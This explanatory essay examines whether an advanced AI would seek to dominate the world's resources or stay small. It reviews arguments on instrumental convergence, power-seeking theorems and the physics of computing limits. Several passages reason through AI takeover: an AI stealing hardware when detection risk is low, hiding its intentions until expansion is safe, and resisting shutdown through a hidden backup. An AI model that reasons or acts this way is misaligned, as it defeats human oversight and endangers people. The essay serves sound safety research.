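# Would an advanced AI gain more from dominating the world or from keeping a small footprint?

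## What would it mean for an AI to dominate, or to stay small?

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the prediction that a sufficiently capable AI would try to get more energy, computers, money and land, at human expense if necessary, because these resources help with nearly any task. The prediction matters most for a *misaligned* AI, which has goals that its developers did not intend and would not want, and for a *superintelligence*, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People fear a *takeover* (also called *domination*), in which an AI or a group of AIs gains control of the world's resources and decisions against human wishes.

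Some writers doubt the prediction. They argue that a capable AI could get what it wants from a modest supply of energy and hardware, and that staying small would let it avoid a fight with the people who own everything else. If staying small does serve most goals better than expanding, a misaligned AI is less dangerous than many researchers think, because it would mostly leave people alone. If it does not, a strong enough AI with seriously mistaken goals would compete with humanity for the same matter and energy.

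*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives several reasons why a superhuman AI that sought power might be catastrophic. Its success could leave humanity powerless, which might be a catastrophe in itself. It could use its power to reach a goal that is terrible for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. While gaining power, it could also kill or enslave people who might later threaten it. An AI with no use for more than a small share of the world's resources would have much less reason to take over, and so less reason to use violence to do it. But its goals could still be terrible for people, and it might achieve them with few resources.

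### Footprint and impact

An AI's *footprint* is the energy, matter, space and computing hardware that it uses. Its *impact* is how much the world differs because the AI acted. A text message takes up a few hundred bytes and almost no energy, but if it convinces depositors that their bank is about to fail, the bank may collapse that day. A warehouse of processors computing digits of pi may draw as much electricity as a town, but if it has no connection to the outside and nobody reads the results, it has little effect beyond its power bill and the heat it gives off.

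Energy use is one part of an AI's impact, because nobody else can use the energy it is using. An AI that used as much electricity as a continent would have an enormous impact whatever it was computing. But a small footprint doesn't limit impact. An AI on a single rack of servers could in principle talk a government into a war. It could even take over while using very little, if it held a veto over human decisions and left the farms and factories running as before. Arguments that an AI would save energy therefore bear directly on how much it would use, and only indirectly on how much it would change or control.

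### Goals, utility and the value of one more unit

A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants because it helps with something else. Most people want money instrumentally. "Want" need not imply feelings. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever its internal machinery. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. If the claim is true, we can predict some of an AI's behavior while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

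Economists describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total, called its expected utility. To explain why an AI would fit this description, Omohundro pointed to agents that don't. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove such faults.

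That argument has limits. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that an agent loses little from incoherent beliefs if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. Tarsney assumes in his own proofs that agents maximize expected utility, but he doubts that optimization must produce such agents. Expected utility maximization is a useful model of a goal-directed AI, though real systems may depart from it.

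*Marginal value* is how much one more unit of a resource adds to an agent's utility. Suppose a chess program's utility is its chance of winning a match. It wins 50 percent of the time with one computer, 70 percent with two, 78 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The second computer has a marginal value of 20 percentage points, and the fourth has a marginal value of only 3. That is still positive, so the program should take the fourth computer if it is free.

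Now suppose that the program would have to steal the fourth computer, with a 10 percent chance that someone notices and switches the program off, which loses the match. If it steals, its chance of winning is 0.9 × 81, or about 73 percent, so it does better to stay with three machines. If the chance of detection falls to 1 percent, stealing gives it a chance of 0.99 × 81, or about 80 percent, and it should steal. With the same goal and hardware, the program does better to steal whenever the detection risk is below about 3.7 percent.

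### Four reasons to stay small

An AI might have a small footprint because it needs few resources to do its job. A better algorithm can do on one machine what used to take a hundred.

An AI might also have a *satiable goal*, one that limited resources can fully, or almost fully, meet. Once it has enough, more resources have little or no value to it, so even a small downside is enough to deter it from expanding.

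Or its developers might have built limits into it. They could try to make it a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. They could also subtract an *impact penalty* from the AI's objective, a term that grows with the AI's effect on the world. Measuring that effect requires a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with the actual one, such as how things would have been if the AI had done nothing.

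Finally, expansion might be too risky for now, as it was for the chess program facing a 10 percent chance of detection. An AI in this position would expand if it could get away with it.

Efficiency, modest goals and built-in limits could each, in principle, keep an AI small even after humans had lost the power to stop it, though efficiency would do so only if the AI didn't use the savings to take on more tasks. Caution would keep it small only while humans could still stop it. The difference may be hard to see from the outside, because a system that is content with its servers and one that is waiting for a better moment to expand can behave identically for years. Good behavior under threat of shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave without that threat.

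### Omohundro: efficiency and acquisition from one premise

Much of the later debate starts from the argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. Money and hardware are not part of that goal, but both help with it, so a robot that plans well enough will try to get them. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

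Omohundro argued that every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), and that having more of these helps with almost any goal. He concluded that a system that maximizes expected utility will tend to acquire more resources and to use the ones it has as efficiently as possible. An AI can acquire resources by exploration and trade or by theft, fraud and murder, and the incentive to acquire them does not by itself take account of harm to others. But he thought the push for efficiency was mostly benign, as it would lead systems to compress their data, improve their algorithms and do no more physical work than a task required.

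Omohundro treated efficiency and resource acquisition as separate drives, and did not argue that the first would weaken the second. His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), already lists both, alongside self-preservation and creativity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives more of the economics. A system should make efficiency improvements early, because each takes effort only once, to discover and install, and the benefit lasts for the rest of the system's life. It should also acquire resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep rivals from using them first.

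The same essay describes what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, which is that a system should divide its resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. If another processor would help the chess robot's search more than it would help its store of openings, the robot should move processors to the search. The principle is a rule for allocating a given stock of resources and doesn't specify when that stock is large enough.

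The parallel is plainest in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where Omohundro reduced each drive to a single conditional. If more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get them, and if better algorithms would help, you should try to improve your algorithms. Anyone who accepts the conditional about algorithms will find it hard to reject the one about resources. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but he called these goals "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

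The example has a weakness, however. The robot in the 2013 essay has a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible, and a robot whose goal has no upper limit can always use another computer, so much of its drive to acquire resources comes from the goal it was given. It would be harder to show the same drive in a robot that only had to win one match on Saturday, and Bostrom considered a case like this.

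### Bostrom: why a superintelligence would not stop at a modest level

Bostrom defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This rules out the argument that a sufficiently wise mind would keep a small footprint because it would lose interest in material things. Bostrom says nobody should assume that a superintelligence would renounce acquisitiveness. His other thesis is instrumental convergence, and his list of convergent goals includes both efficiency and resources.

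Bostrom treats efficiency as part of "technological perfection". An agent has reason to seek better ways of turning inputs into things it values, using cheaper materials and less energy, as long as the gain exceeds the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it. He treats resource acquisition as another instrumental goal "for much the same reasons". Omohundro agrees, and neither presents efficiency as a substitute for acquiring resources.

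Bostrom then calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world. That supposition draws on the fact that people often accumulate wealth for status, mates and influence. First, he argues, mature technology could convert basic resources into almost anything, such as faster thought, a longer life, backups, perimeter defenses or whole simulated civilizations, and such projects could easily use more than a planet's resources. Second, additional resources would become much easier to acquire. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds, a single successful launch is enough for it to gradually settle much of the observable universe, provided that nobody lives there already.

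The argument rests mainly on how little effort it would take to acquire more resources, because this can make them worth acquiring even when their marginal value is tiny. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still harvest the stars to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build stronger defenses around it. Discounting the future heavily would not stop it either. Such an agent gives little weight today to resources that a probe will gather in 100 million years, but it gives equally little weight to the effort of launching the probe at that time, so discounting does not change whether the gain outweighs the effort.

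Bostrom's extreme case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do will keep testing and acquiring what it needs for the tests. Bostrom says this holds only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent. If there is even a small downside, further tests eventually stop being worthwhile, so the example does not show that an AI with a modest goal would fight a war for the resources to keep checking its work.

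The argument about living space also applies to digital minds, since software runs on physical hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to their 2025 book. Humans did not evolve a fondness for what lies a hundred meters underground, but they dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal. Likewise, an AI that cared only about the digital realm would still have uses for matter and energy, to make more hardware and to cool it.

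Bostrom allows substantial exceptions. An agent may not gain from expanding if it lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, or if it competes with agents of similar power. One that starts late may find that others have already taken the accessible cosmos. Even a superintelligence that is only unsure whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic questions that, he admits, nobody fully understands yet. He also lists reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology, such as a binding promise or a final value that forbids it.

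Most of these exceptions concern competition and the resources that expansion takes, and several could disappear as technology improves or rivals fall behind. Bostrom's main argument also assumes that the expanding agent is a *singleton*, which faces no significant rivals or opposition and can set policy for the whole world by itself. His case for limitless expansion is strong for such an agent, but it applies much less to an AI that still has to contend with humans and decide whether becoming a singleton is worth a fight.

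Even an agent that finds resources useful may not seize them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that to support fears of catastrophe, one must show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the formal theorems about power establish this. Omohundro's robot robs the bank because nothing in its utility function counts against robbery. We cannot work out from the logic of instrumental goals whether developers will build powerful systems with goals that narrow, because that depends on how AI training turns out.

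## Do most goals give an AI a reason to seek power?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that resources help with almost any goal. Several researchers have since tried to prove something similar by asking what share of all possible goals an agent could pursue better from a more powerful position. Such a proof needs a definition of power and a way to count goals, and most of the disagreement is about how to count them.

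### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). In each state the agent picks an action, which determines either the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that reward whenever it visits the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, the far future matters almost as much as the present. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

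Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can expect to collect if it starts in state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of s by averaging this over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit, such as permanent shutdown, has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only get that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers. With three states it is 3/4.

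These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If every one rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to get a result that doesn't depend on this choice. In their main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down for good. Each room has two states, and the agent can't leave a room once it enters. It can stay in either state of the right-hand room but in only one state of the left-hand room. The right-hand room therefore offers the same options as the left-hand room, under different labels, plus one more.

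If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes going right best. Every reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so among all the ways of reshuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favor right as favor left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most", which is a weak sense of the word because a tie would satisfy it. They also prove that for at least some sets of rewards, strictly more reshufflings favor the side with more options.

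Their more widely applicable result is about agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends not to end up in any *particular* state where it could stay forever, because there are usually other such states. In Pac-Man, going left into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can go on to thousands of other long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions one could define on the game, including those that look nothing like its real score.

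Even in this model, the best action sometimes leads to less power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action keeps three final states within reach and another keeps only two of them. When rewards are random, the second action is optimal two thirds of the time, because those two states take longer to reach through the first.

Turner and colleagues' proofs are about options, not resources. They extrapolate, without proving it, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They write that they do not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They also caution that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and can rarely observe their whole environment.

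### Two doors

Turner later worked out how strong the tendency is, in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. As a small example, suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. Door A leads to a single outcome, and door B lets the agent pick freely among n other outcomes. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we assume that any reshuffling of the same utilities over the outcomes is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, each of the n + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the favorite lies behind door B with probability n/(n + 1). That is 50 percent for n = 1, 90 percent for n = 9 and 99 percent for n = 99. If staying in operation leaves trillions of outcomes open and shutdown leaves one, nearly every goal favors staying in operation.

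But the calculation assumes that the agent cares about the differences between the outcomes. Suppose the AI wants only to keep one server running and answering questions correctly. Door A leaves it with its server. Door B also gives it control of the rest of the world, which it can arrange in 99 ways, and the server runs equally well in all of them. The AI values all 100 outcomes equally, so it has no reason to prefer door B, and it would choose door A if going through door B were even slightly harder or riskier. If the AI valued the 99 arrangements equally but valued the outcome behind door A differently, there would be only two outcomes to compare, and the probability that it prefers door B would fall from 99 percent to 50 percent.

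Reshuffling the utilities hides such cases. If we reshuffle the utilities of an AI that cares only about its server, we nearly always get an AI with strong preferences about unrelated things, such as the far side of the Moon. A result that holds for most of the reshuffled goals may therefore not hold for the original goal, or for local goals as a group. Bostrom would reply that controlling the world could make the server safer, in which case the outcomes do differ for the AI. But counting outcomes can't establish how much the extra control helps.

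Turner now rejects applying his scaling result to real systems. In a May 2023 note, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He writes that reward functions mostly serve to adjust the network during training and are not goals, and that the resulting policies are not optimal. He adds that his follow-up work moved away from optimal policies and treats reward functions more realistically.

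### Random goals in decision trees

Tarsney avoids some of these assumptions by using decision trees with a finite number of choices, chance events and final outcomes. Only the final outcomes have utility, so the agent need not add up rewards along the way. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent's power depends on which lotteries it can get.

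He draws the agent's utility function at random under three conditions. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes must not change how likely they are to be drawn, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others. He then proves how such an agent would choose between two positions, A and B, under four notions of B giving more power than A.

| What B offers compared with A | What a random agent does |
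|---|---|
| All of A's lotteries and some others | Is more likely to choose B |
| All of A's lotteries, plus the ability to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | Almost certainly chooses B |
| A relabeled copy of A's lotteries and some others | Is at least as likely to choose B |
| A relabeled copy of A's lotteries, plus the ability to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | Is more likely to choose B |

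The third result is weaker than the first because the additional lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen B anyway.

Survival fits the first row fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power would fall under the second row if they helped with every possible end, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The formal support for acquiring resources, which would enlarge an AI's footprint, is therefore weaker than the support for staying in operation.

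Most real choices fit none of the four rows, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the others worth 1, prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the others worth 0, prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. So neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict the choice of an agent with unknown goals.

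An agent's choices are easier to predict when it could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes), so no other position serves any goal over outcomes better. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are more informative about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than about one in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful can't aspire to that and pursuing power is risky. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, or that would have to give up a lot to get it. An AI with a satiable goal and a secure server could well be such an agent.

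One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves the formal conditions for future work.

### Having power and pursuing it

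In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow objects that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. People often reply that acquiring things would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is already assuming something about its desires.

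He also lets the agent care about its own actions as well as their results. For example, a system that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike stopping to seize more computers. If we draw the desirability of each combination of action and result independently, without favoring any of them, then in a one-off decision between two actions the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one yields ten times as many computers.

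This result leaves out the main reason to want computers, which is what an agent can do with them later. Gallow's treatment of sequences of decisions partly accounts for this. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. Today's prize has a 50 percent chance of being better than any particular later one, but a much smaller chance of being better than all of them, so, as with the two doors, a random agent will probably wait. Gallow accepts that random agents are biased toward choices that allow more choices later. He finds that they are also biased toward leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping their present desires.

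He denies that a bias toward further choices amounts to a bias toward survival or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so a random agent will probably pull the trigger. Killing off humanity might leave an AI with fewer choices to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. Even if an AI is more likely to do one thing than another, the probability of its doing that thing may still be low.

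The roulette example depends on the safe option closing off all further choices, but staying alive usually keeps them open. If most of the plans an AI might prefer begin with getting more computers, an AI with random preferences will probably begin that way, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans. On the distinction between "more likely" and "likely", Tarsney observes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

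Critics have also attacked the way Gallow spreads probability over desires. Gallow replied by asking which distribution they would use instead, since he had picked the most natural one he could find for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. That is a fair challenge, but the relevant distribution is the one that AI training produces, and we can't derive it from our ignorance of the agent's desires.

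### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

Thorstad separates three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim he finds unproven, adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

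The informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, which would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if an AI gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so much that more of it could outweigh the loss. The known examples of goals going wrong in training fall well short of this, and many come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

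The refusal is weak evidence, however. It shows that the model can predict what people would find acceptable, but a system can do this without being motivated to act acceptably. Thorstad points out that a system that aimed to disempower people would not serve its goals by telling them. He has a stronger case when he asks for evidence that training errors grow to the required size, because this is an empirical question that the theorems don't address.

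His first complaint is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern resistance to shutdown. Such resistance helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try. One reply is that people operate the off switch, so an AI that wants to stay on has some reason to want control over them. How much control it would want depends on what else would keep it running, and a hidden backup might be enough.

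Thorstad's second complaint is that the counting proves too much. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states forever but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. So either we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case the number of states doesn't matter.

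The best response is to accept that only differences the agent cares about should count. An agent can surely bring about more kinds of things by acting in the world than by counting sheep, so many goals would still favor acting. But this response requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorems were meant to work without that knowledge. The same problem arose with the AI that wanted only to keep its server running.

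Finally, Thorstad argues that we can't learn much about how an actual agent will behave by reshuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers reversed would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings that favor a crime without making him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On that reading, the theorems show that something in the training has to push goals away from power-seeking, but not how strongly.

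### How much power?

Even where the counting works, it measures what share of goals favor more power, not how strongly they favor it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and an AI can already secure any one of 100 of them. If it takes over, it can secure any one of the 1,000. If each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favorite, there is a 90 percent chance that its favorite is among the 900 it can secure only by taking over. So 90 percent of goals favor takeover if takeover has no downside.

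Suppose each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of the 100 outcomes available without takeover is worth 0.990 on average, and the best of all 1,000 is worth 0.999. Takeover therefore gains the AI less than 0.01 on average, and a 1 percent risk of ending up with nothing would more than cancel that. If instead one outcome, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the AI expects 0.1 without takeover and 1 with it. It would then be better off attempting takeover even if the attempt had an 80 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. Both ways of assigning utilities treat all outcomes alike, and in both, 90 percent of goals favor takeover when it has no downside.

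Tarsney says the most interesting thing to calculate would be the probability that a superintelligent agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. He leaves the calculation to others because it requires well-founded assumptions about which utility functions such an agent is likely to have.

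## If an AI can do much with little, will it want less?

How much an AI would gain from more resources depends partly on how much it can do with what it has. Today's computers waste nearly all the energy they use, measured against what physics allows. An AI that wasted less could do far more thinking on the same power supply, and several writers have concluded that very advanced minds would stay small. Most of their physics is sound, but their conclusion also depends on an assumption about what such a mind wants.

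### How little energy computing needs

Computers give off heat partly because they erase things. When a machine resets a bit, two possible states become one, and the disorder that leaves the memory has to go somewhere else, normally as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this can take, now called Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. At 3 K, close to the temperature of space far from any star, it is a hundredth of that.

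At Landauer's limit, one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could power 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures a second at 300 K. No real chip comes near this. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the best possible efficiency of CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. CMOS can't reach Landauer's limit because a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold its value reliably, one multiplication switches at least about 30 transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires that carry the results.

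Even at the CMOS limit, one gigawatt, about the output of one power station, could power 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations a second. That would match nearly five billion human brains if each brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second to match, a common guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues cite a figure of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips to double, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years. So an AI might not need a continent's electricity to do an enormous amount of thinking.

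Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes the only known way around it. In a logically reversible computation, the outputs always determine the inputs. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because it gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs. A reversible machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, it needs energy only to set up the input and write down the answer.

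In practice a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing information, which uses energy. It also loses energy to a kind of friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) note in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that in the most realistic models, the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A machine that runs at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much energy per operation, but it takes ten such machines to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore saves energy partly by using more hardware, which also counts toward an AI's footprint.

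Cold computing has a similar drawback. In space a computer can lose heat only by radiating it, and a surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates a ten-thousandth as much. Radiating one gigawatt takes about 2.2 square kilometers of radiator at 300 K. At 3 K it takes an area about a third larger than the surface of the Earth, allowing for the faint radiation the radiator absorbs from the sky. A joule does 100 times as much computing at 3 K as at 300 K, but the computer has to be huge or run on very little power.

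Delay also slows large computers. Light travels only 16 centimeters in one clock tick of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a signal straight through the Earth would take 42 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million ticks. Moving data takes energy too. Sending one bit off a chip uses 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, at least 300 million times Landauer's limit at room temperature. These are good physical reasons for a single, tightly connected mind to be compact, but they don't limit how much it can own or how many separate projects it can run. For example, an AI would lose little by checking a million proofs in a million different places.

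### City-states and empires

Most arguments that advanced minds would stay compact come from work on Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations even though they have had plenty of time to spread through the galaxy. These arguments are about civilizations in general, including our own descendants. In many of them, the civilizations are assumed to be "postbiological", made up of digital minds or machines, but few are about an AI with a particular final goal.

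In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts two models of civilization. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps using more matter and energy. A "city-state" stays in its home planetary system, perhaps with a few neighboring ones, and tries to make better use of what it has. He argues that past a certain size, delay, noise and limited bandwidth make a civilization less efficient.

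He gives several reasons to expect city-states. Natural selection gave living things a tendency to fill every available niche, but digital minds need not inherit it. Molecular nanotechnology would stretch resources so far that there would be no economic need to expand. Conquest takes a lot of resources, especially when someone resists, and a government can turn an empire's forces on its own citizens. A civilization need not leave even when its star dies, because fusion converts less than 1 percent of a star's mass into energy, and the gravity of the remnant could provide at least ten times as much.

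The point about natural selection is a good answer to anyone who predicts expansion from human history, but not to Omohundro and Bostrom, whose case for acquiring resources didn't rely on inherited instincts. The argument from nanotechnology assumes the disputed claim that a mind that gets more out of each ton of matter will want fewer tons.

A city-state is also large by human standards. Ćirković defines an advanced civilization as one that uses all the energy resources of its home planetary system. If an AI built a city-state around the Sun, leaving other stars alone would do little to protect the people already living here.

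Two years earlier, Ćirković and Bradbury had proposed in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that advanced civilizations would move to the edge of the galaxy because computing takes less energy in the cold. Starlight thins out toward the rim, so solid objects there are cooler. Far enough out, the amount of computing per joule grows with the square root of the distance from the galaxy's center, until the temperature reaches the floor of about 2.7 K set by the cosmic background radiation. Matter also becomes scarce toward the rim, which limits how far out a civilization would benefit from moving. Ćirković and Bradbury expect these civilizations to be compact and to travel as stored information, which takes few resources.

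The theory depends on the assumption that advanced civilizations will process information as efficiently as possible. Ćirković and Bradbury call this their most controversial assumption, and defend it by saying that such civilizations will want the greatest possible computing capacity as well as efficiency. But moving from room temperature to the coldest natural surroundings improves Landauer's limit by a factor of only about 100, while the galaxy has more than 100 billion stars. A mind that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore gain far more by collecting matter than by moving somewhere cold.

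The futurist John Smart goes further in his 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*. It proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient machinery until they end up in something like a black hole. Civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be rare developmental failures. As a test, Smart predicts that a civilization's stray radio signals should reliably stop as it matures.

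In a later essay, Smart supports the idea with history, saying that the most complex networks have always become denser and smaller. Computers did become denser, but people also built far more of them, and total energy use went up. Smart also expects postbiological minds to be more ethical and self-restrained than we are, but concedes that little science exists to prove or disprove such beliefs. One reader replied that today's corporations are "paperclip maximizers" and that robots might simply extend them.

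As explanations for the silent sky, these theories share a weakness. They require many separate civilizations to behave alike for separate reasons, and a single exception would leave visible traces. Ćirković (2009), in the later review *Fermi's Paradox*, says we should prefer explanations without that requirement. The standard is looser for AI if humans build only one superintelligence. Only its behavior would matter, so a theory that holds for most minds but not all would still be reassuring. Exceptions would matter again if humans built thousands, as they do with civilizations.

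### Waiting for a colder universe

The universe is cooling as it expands, so an efficient civilization might save its energy for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that old civilizations may be "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot season. The background temperature will fall from about 3 K to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K over the next 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

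Despite this apparently strong case for staying home, the civilization in Sandberg and colleagues' main scenario expands first, to secure raw materials and keep others from taking them, and only then goes dormant. It might then use almost no energy for a trillion years while controlling thousands of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues assume that more resources help with nearly all goals. They mention in a footnote that civilizations with limited wants might be content to stay home, but add that this would be risky if expansionist civilizations were around.

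Bennett and colleagues dispute the thermodynamics. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls as the universe cools only if a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation, and today's universe has many other places to put it. For example, a civilization with a hot tank and a cold tank could run an engine between them and use its power to erase bits, with the cold tank taking up the disorder, until the two tanks reached the same temperature. Each bit of order used up this way erases one bit of error, however warm the background radiation is.

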